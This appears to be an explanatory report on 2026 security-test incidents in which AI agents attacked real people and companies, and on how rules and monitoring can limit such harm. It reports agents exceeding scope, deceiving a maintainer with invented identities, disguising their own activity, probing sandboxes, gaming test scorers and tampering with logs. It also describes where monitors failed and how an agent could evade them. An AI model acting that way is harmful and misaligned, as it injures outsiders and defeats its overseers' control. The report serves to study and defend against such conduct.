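In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and companies during security tests. These cases are more direct evidence than the analogy with human insiders. The best-documented are one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, and four incidents in tests for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

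All of the incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. These exercises measure how much a model could help an attacker, so testers switch off the filters that normally stop it from helping with hacking. The agents therefore had instructions to attack, but the people and companies they attacked were not their assigned targets.

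### An attack on an open-source project

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 exceeded the exercise's scope in nine of its 43 runs.

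In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

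Few rules restricted the agents. AISI had put them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from its other systems, and none tried to break out. But it had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people. The agents went far beyond the exercise, and some of their actions violated the terms of service of GitHub, which hosted the project. But they didn't break any rule that AISI's software enforced.

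On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from one of the test systems. The unsanctioned activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the conduct sooner.

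A human maintainer refused the malicious code, so it never entered the project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The test design partly explains the agents' behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. However, agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

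### Replaying the attack with clearer facts

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model would have stopped if the facts had been clearer:

1. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that misdescribed real people as simulated.
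2. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator invented the results of its actions, so the replays could not affect anyone.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

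After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 replays. Operators would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might have more effect. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every replay ended in a harmful action.

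Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also often continued in situations where they said the attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human developers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task.

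Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it did not:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
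| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 held back mainly when it predicted that the attack would fail, so its result is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI's later, more capable models attempted delivery more often.

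The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their behaviour, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real.

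### Anthropic's missing isolation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident as a coordinated, multi-day hack.

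Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, and the company later found a fourth. All four happened in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts stated that the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

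| Model | What the agent did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an unrelated organisation's machine and read personal information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name, and downloaded user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
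| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Looked for a new target after its own shut down, and broke into a company's systems | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Only the internal research model stopped because it realised its target was real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time.

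The agents broke no technical rule in force, because the intended block on internet access was missing. Their prompts stated that there was no internet access, but did not forbid using it or specify which systems were off limits. The false statement about internet access may have made matters worse by giving the agents a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

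In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but interpreted them differently when it was trying to complete the task.

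### Searching 481 million transcripts

The first search covered 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July, and Anthropic had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its findings, and neither had detected the intrusion.

To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, but the search missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. The company found the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The batch included the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January.

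Anthropic then searched far more widely, covering about 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations, training and other uses. It did this in two stages:

1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts.
2. Claude reviewed those transcripts for harmful conduct.

The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. People could not realistically have done the second stage, because at five minutes per transcript it would have occupied more than 400 people for a year.

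Finding all four incidents again is only weak evidence that the search missed nothing, because at the 95% confidence level it could still be missing up to about 53% of such incidents. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it started searching, so a different kind of misconduct might have been harder to find.

The incidents had gone unnoticed for so long partly because Anthropic had watched only some of its high-risk tests in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Three of the four incidents were each confined to a single run, and a company that reviews one transcript in 100 has a 99% chance of missing such an incident.

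### How the monitors performed afterwards

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it had found first. It tested several kinds:

- **Hacking filters**, which block requests and actions that could assist a cyberattack.
- **Auto Mode**, the AI monitor for Claude Code, which judges each action before it runs.
- **An offline monitor**, which reads transcripts afterwards and mainly looks for sabotage.

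The percentages show the share of the agent's actions that each monitor blocked or flagged:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking filters | More than 40% | More than 40% | More than 40% |
| Auto Mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged the incident, but no rate given |
| Offline monitor, without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

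The hacking filters would have stopped all three incidents, because a single flagged turn can end a session. Testers turn them off because they would also stop the exercises, each of which begins with an instruction to break into something. All three versions of the filters that Anthropic tested reacted to these opening instructions, before the agent had done anything wrong.

Auto Mode had a similar difficulty with the internal research model. Its instructions were not to block legitimate exercise activity, and the attack on a real company looked much like an ordinary exercise. The monitor would have needed information about who owned the target to tell them apart.

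Anthropic expects that Auto Mode would have prevented harm in the Opus 4.7 incident and broadly stopped Mythos 5, but its evidence is limited. In replays, Opus 4.7 generally abandoned its attack on the real target when blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the blocked action. Anthropic didn't run enough replays to establish how often these attempts would have succeeded.

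The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's stated reasoning that the environment was simulated. Société Générale's staff similarly closed alerts about Kerviel based on his own explanations. The monitor caught the internal research model's misconduct, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and described it.

Anthropic has since added a monitor that can block an action and end the run when an agent probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gains internet access. The company found that this monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but this is a favourable test because it built the monitor in response to them. The tests also used transcripts of known misconduct, so they mostly measure how often monitors miss misconduct, not how often they would interrupt harmless work.

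### A missing rule and a permission that was too broad

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is convincing, because the agents reached their victims through an internet connection that they should not have had. Blocking that connection would have stopped them whatever they believed about their targets. These incidents are therefore good evidence for deterministic rules.

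Anthropic's experiments with reminders support the same conclusion, since they show how unreliable a written instruction can be. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An enforced block does not weaken this way, even in a run of nearly 1,900 actions like this one.

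The wording and timing of information also affected the model's behavior. In all of Anthropic's replays, one unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious software by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated alternative. In AISI's replays, 16 statements about the maintainer did not stop it, possibly because AISI intervened when the model was about to submit code it had already prepared, whereas Anthropic intervened just before the model committed to its plan.

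But Anthropic had intended to isolate the agents, and for months neither it nor Irregular knew that the isolation was missing. The block therefore failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation and to have the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses.

The AISI incident is better evidence of what rules can miss, because the agents used access they were supposed to have. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would have changed nothing. AISI (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

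Narrower rules might well have stopped the attack. The agents needed the internet to download tools, so AISI could have allowed downloads from a list of approved sites and blocked everything else. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to these exercises. The incident is therefore clearer evidence that broad permissions are dangerous than that no rule could contain such an agent.

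That limit would matter more for an agent whose job is to contribute to open-source projects, because its operator would have to let it submit code to outsiders. A rule could make it harder for the agent to invent supporters by restricting it to one account, but could not reliably distinguish a useful change from a malicious one. Someone would have to examine the code, as the maintainer did in July.

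### Agents pursuing assigned tasks

The agents in these incidents were pursuing tasks people had given them, so the incidents are imperfect evidence about agents with their own aims. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that an agent had a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. These findings come from Anthropic's own investigation, but METR has agreed to conduct an independent one with access to transcripts and staff.

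The AISI incident came closer to subversion, since the agent used false identities and disguised its actions. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged this behaviour severe. But the agent deceived outsiders to finish its exercise, and no agent attacked AISI's own systems.

A subversive agent would probably be harder to catch. Mythos 5 had no evident plan to avoid AISI's network monitoring, and the transfers that exposed it were conspicuous. An agent that knew about the monitoring could have chosen a less unusual route or spread its activity over a longer period. It could also have kept incriminating statements out of its reasoning, which would have weakened any monitor that relied on such statements.

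Some of the remedies that worked in Anthropic's replays also depend on the agent being willing to stop. A note from the operator saying that access was prohibited ended Opus 4.7's attack every time. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up at least eight times, but the command did not work. A working way to quit could prevent some misconduct by agents like these, but an agent with its own aim would have little reason to use it.

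The tests may exaggerate how often agents misbehave, because agents were told to attack, safeguards were switched off and the tasks were sometimes impossible to complete. Ordinary work seldom combines all three conditions. However, Anthropic also simulated software engineering, data and infrastructure work in which an agent could finish only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

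## What the cases share, and how rules and monitoring work together

The four human insiders and the two best-documented AI cases compare as follows:

| Case | Rules in force | Did the conduct break them? | What exposed it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen | Need-to-know rules and espionage laws, with software limits on some files | Yes, the written rules, but the software permitted most of his searches | A Russian source | About 21 years |
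| Jérôme Kerviel | A limit of €125 million on his desk's net exposure | Yes, but his false records hid most of the excess | A capital calculation, then a phone call to a supposed counterparty | About two and a half years |
| Edward Snowden | Access permissions, traffic alerts and a ban on removing classified files | Yes, the ban on removal, but his administrator powers covered bulk copying | His absence from work and the first news story | About 11 months, though he disputes the starting date |
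| Linwei Ding | Confidentiality terms and data-loss software | Yes, the written terms, but his new files passed the software's checks | A later upload, then news of his pitch in Beijing | About 19 months |
| Agents in AISI's test | A sandbox with open internet access | No rule that AISI's software enforced, though they broke GitHub's terms | An alert about unusual data transfers | About three days |
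| Agents in Anthropic's tests | A block on internet access, which was missing | No working rule | A search of old transcripts | Up to about seven months |

The rules in force did not stop the conduct in any of these cases, which is to be expected in a sample of known failures. How the conduct was discovered is more informative. Automatic checks gave the first sign of Kerviel's fraud and of the attack in AISI's test. In the other cases, the decisive prompt came from outside. Even Anthropic began searching its transcripts only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident.

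Operators discovered the AI agents' conduct much sooner than employers discovered the human insiders. This is weak evidence about subversive agents, because none of the agents in these two cases had an evident plan to hide from its operator.

### Three recurring gaps

The most common gap is that an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. Hanssen was entitled to read many of the secrets he sold, Snowden's job involved copying files in bulk, and AISI had deliberately given its agents the internet access they misused.

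OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives an example without hostile intent. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and the agent tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The rules may permit the vendor and the amount, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. According to the guide, an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, while conventional software would stop because renewal is not one of its programmed steps. The agent, however, may infer that renewal is part of its task.

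Software can also apply a correct rule properly and still fail because its input is false. Kerviel's invented trades made a huge bet look small, Ding's copied files no longer named Google as their author, and a borrowed certificate made Snowden look like his colleague.

False input can mislead monitoring as well. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work.

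The remaining gap is that an agent may have authority over the controls meant to contain it. Kerviel could edit the records used to check his own trading limit, and Snowden helped run the systems that restricted other people. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", it does both because its permissions allow both. A subversive agent with the same access could delete the logs without anyone asking.

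### Where the cases do not fit

Anthropic's incidents didn't involve any of these gaps. The planned block on internet access was a good rule and would have worked if someone had checked that it was on.

In the OpenAI incident that reached Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents broke through isolation that was in place, using a flaw in an internal store of software packages. Better-written rules would not have closed that flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first used the store unexpectedly in May, about two months before the intrusion, to send one another messages. Monitoring that caught these messages might have warned OpenAI early, if someone had understood their significance.

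The human cases support using rules as well as monitoring. The FBI had logs of Hanssen's searches but didn't read them, and Société Générale investigated dozens of alerts about Kerviel and closed them. Blocking uploads to personal cloud accounts would have hindered Ding more than keeping another log that nobody read.

### Harm per day and days undetected

A simple model illustrates how the two layers limit a loss. Suppose the rules allow an agent to cause at most *r* dollars of harm a day, and the operator detects and stops it after *t* days. Then:

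loss ≤ *r* × *t*

With a cap of $10,000 a day and 30 days undetected, the agent can cause a loss of at most $300,000. Tightening the cap or detecting the agent sooner gives these results:

| Daily cap | Days undetected | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30 | $300,000 |
| $5,000 | 30 | $150,000 |
| $10,000 | 15 | $150,000 |
| $5,000 | 15 | $75,000 |

Halving either the payment cap or the detection time halves the maximum loss, so an operator can start with whichever change has the smaller drawback. A lower cap delays large legitimate payments, while faster detection requires more checking.

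The factors can also affect each other. Small thefts are usually harder to notice than large ones, so lowering the cap may delay detection. If halving the cap doubled the time to detection, the maximum loss would still be $300,000.

The cap has to limit the harm itself. Kerviel's limit applied to a figure he could falsify, so it did not cap *r*. He built the ruinous position in just over two weeks, so an average rate of harm over the whole fraud would not have shown the danger.

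*t* also keeps growing after someone notices a problem. Google spotted one of Ding's uploads on 2 December but did not suspend his access until about 29 December. OpenAI's guide warns that stopping an AI agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave an access token valid in another service, and revoking the token may not halt work already under way, so *t* keeps growing until the operator has done both.

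The model fails when a single irreversible act does all the damage. If an agent publishes a customer list, the loss may be complete within seconds, so detecting it in 15 days instead of 30 prevents very little of the harm. The operator then needs to limit the worst thing the agent can do without anyone else's approval, which the guide calls the "maximum completed effect".

A minor case from August 2026 shows how ordinary such acts can be. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

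### When both layers miss the same acts

Suppose the rules miss 5% of harmful acts and monitoring misses 20%. Out of 1,000 harmful acts, the rules block 950 and let 50 through. If the two layers fail independently, monitoring catches 40 of those 50 and misses the other 10, for a combined miss rate of 1%.

More generally:

share that both miss = share the rules miss × share of those that monitoring also misses

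| Monitoring's miss rate for acts the rules let through | Share of all harmful acts that both miss |
|---|---|
| 20%, if failures are independent | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

A subversive agent pushes the result towards 5% by looking for acts that both layers treat as normal. Snowden's copying was normal for an administrator, so the access rules allowed it and it triggered no traffic alerts.

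Even 5% can understate the danger, because it is a share of all the harmful acts an agent might attempt. An agent that knew exactly which acts escaped both layers could attempt only those and succeed every time. The combined figure is more useful for agents that cause harm by mistake, since they don't choose their mistakes to evade the controls.

A rule that works prevents the act, while monitoring often detects it afterwards, so the 40 acts that monitoring catches may already have caused some harm.

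Layers of control are less likely to fail together if they rely on different evidence. At Société Générale, the exposure limit and the manager's daily check relied on the same evidence. One lesson in OpenAI's incident report is to make the controls for prevention, detection and mitigation independent of one another.

AISI's test is a more encouraging example. The agent got around some of GitHub's restrictions by using Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI, this use of Tor triggered the security alert, so evading one organisation's control exposed the agent to another's. An operator can try to create the same effect by monitoring the routes an agent would need to take around each rule.

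### How AI agents differ from employees

Official guidance on insider threats does not yet fully address AI agents. In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material covers the use of AI to deceive employees, but not agents that have their own access. Pistillo and colleagues note that most US government frameworks define an insider as a person, so existing programmes may not cover AI models at all.

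The underlying principles probably carry over to AI agents. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public about agent security, respondents widely agreed that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

An operator can monitor an AI agent more fully than an employer can monitor an employee, because the operator can record every tool call and often the agent's written reasoning. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that these logs can be so large and repetitive that the important entries are hard to find. Tools may also act outside the system that the operator monitors.

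An operator can also replay an agent's decisions, as AISI's researchers did with Mythos 5, whereas nobody could replay Hanssen's decision to sell secrets in 1979. Replays are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* draws a parallel with employees who pass every audit and do valuable work but slightly misunderstand the organisation's goals, which becomes apparent only in unfamiliar conditions.

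Other differences favour the agent. Copies of a model share the same faults, whereas employees vary. Suppose each of 100 employees independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt. On average one will be corrupt, and the chance that all 100 are is practically zero. Now suppose a company runs 100 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of having a wrong aim. The average is still one corrupt agent, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are corrupt.

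Copies of a model can share a fault and still act differently. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 stayed within scope in most of its runs. But copies can work together. In the OpenAI incident, which involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, METR found that agents had coordinated for days to trick the software that scored their test, and had tried to tamper with logs.

Agents can also act faster than people can review their work. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes agents as combining an insider's access with an outsider's ability to act at scale, which could overwhelm security methods that rely on human labour.

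Finally, agents lack the colleagues, finances and private lives that exposed many human insiders. CISA's *Detecting and Identifying Insider Threats* cites research showing that malicious acts by employees are rarely spontaneous and usually follow a deliberate decision. The time between the decision and the act gives colleagues a chance to notice a grievance or a change in behaviour. An agent may begin and finish a harmful act within a single task. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that the insider risk from agents arises from their autonomy, so an agent needs no grievance or greed to pose one.

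In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones. They point out that security staff already struggle to identify valid warning signs in people and know even less about what to look for in AI.

People outside the organisation may partly replace the missing colleagues. In AISI's test, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it safely in an isolated environment. Tips from customers and suppliers already help expose fraud, so an operator could give everyone who deals with its agents an easy way to report strange behaviour to a person.

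### What each layer should do

Rules are best suited to harms that the operator can describe in advance and cannot accept even once. They should enforce least privilege and require approval for irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate gives system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples of such actions, and advises that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Agents should also be unable to change their own privileges or write to their logs.

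OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. If the payment service enforces the daily cap, the cap still applies to an agent that finds another route to the service. OpenAI also distinguishes enforced limits from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews an action and recommends asking a person. An advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

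Monitoring is better suited to harms that depend on a sequence of actions or on their purpose. Whoever monitors the invoice agent has to know its task, because the payment alone doesn't show that renewing a subscription falls outside that task. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing what an agent says it intends with what it does, and its current goals with the ones its operator approved.

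Someone also has to check the agent's explanations against evidence from other sources. The same guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs. Logs alone may not be enough, since the log in Microsoft's toolkit records attempts rather than outcomes. For a payment, the bank or the supplier would provide better evidence.

Detection reduces the loss only if someone can act on it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that organisations be able to interrupt or halt an agent while it works. Pistillo and colleagues propose that the US government define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, so that staff don't have to argue about the standard during an incident. Whoever has the power to suspend an agent should also not benefit from its output, as Kerviel's managers did from his.

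Suppose an invoice agent with a cap of $10,000 a day starts paying a supplier for goods that nobody ordered. The layers could work together like this:

1. The payment service allows each payment, because the supplier is on the approved list and the total stays below the cap.
2. Monitoring software compares payments with deliveries. It finds that payments to this supplier have doubled while deliveries have not changed.
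3. A reviewer asks the agent for the reason. It answers that the warehouse placed urgent orders.
4. The reviewer phones the warehouse manager, who knows of no such orders.
5. The reviewer stops the agent, revokes its payment credentials and searches for similar payments by other copies.

If this takes 30 days, the cap limits the loss to $300,000. No single payment looks wrong, so checking each payment more strictly against the same rules would not expose the fraud sooner.

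### Costs and fallible monitors

Faster detection may cost more than it saves. In the simple model, cutting the time to detection from 30 days to 15 saves at most $150,000 per incident. If incidents happen once in ten years, that is at most $15,000 a year, far less than a reviewer's salary. But if a company runs 100 copies, each with its own cap, a fault they all share could raise the saving to $1.5 million a year, which might far exceed the cost of extra monitoring.

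OpenAI warns that strict rules can push staff towards less well-governed tools if they obstruct legitimate work. Detailed records of prompts and documents also create privacy obligations, and the monitoring system could leak sensitive data. OpenAI suggests keeping enough evidence to reconstruct an action without collecting everything the agent read.

A more basic objection is that monitors can fail too, as Société Générale's control staff and Anthropic's offline monitor did. A second monitor watching the first helps only if it does not make the same mistakes.

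This objection rules out relying on monitoring alone, but it is much weaker when rules limit the damage. A monitor that misses the invoice fraud on its first monthly check may catch it on the second, and the cap still limits the loss to $600,000. Planted test cases can help measure the miss rate here too, although a subversive agent's behavior may be harder to detect than the test cases.

If a monitor can suspend agents, false alarms could halt important work, and an attacker could trigger them on purpose. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting automatic responses to narrow measures approved in advance and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to people. For the invoice agent, software could freeze payments to one supplier while a person decides whether to shut the agent down.

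These measures are not enough when a single permitted act could cause unacceptable harm and approval would take too long. The remaining option is to keep the agent out of that work. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, including the NSA, advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By June, Pistillo and colleagues report, the US military had authorised staff-created agents to work with its most sensitive unclassified data.
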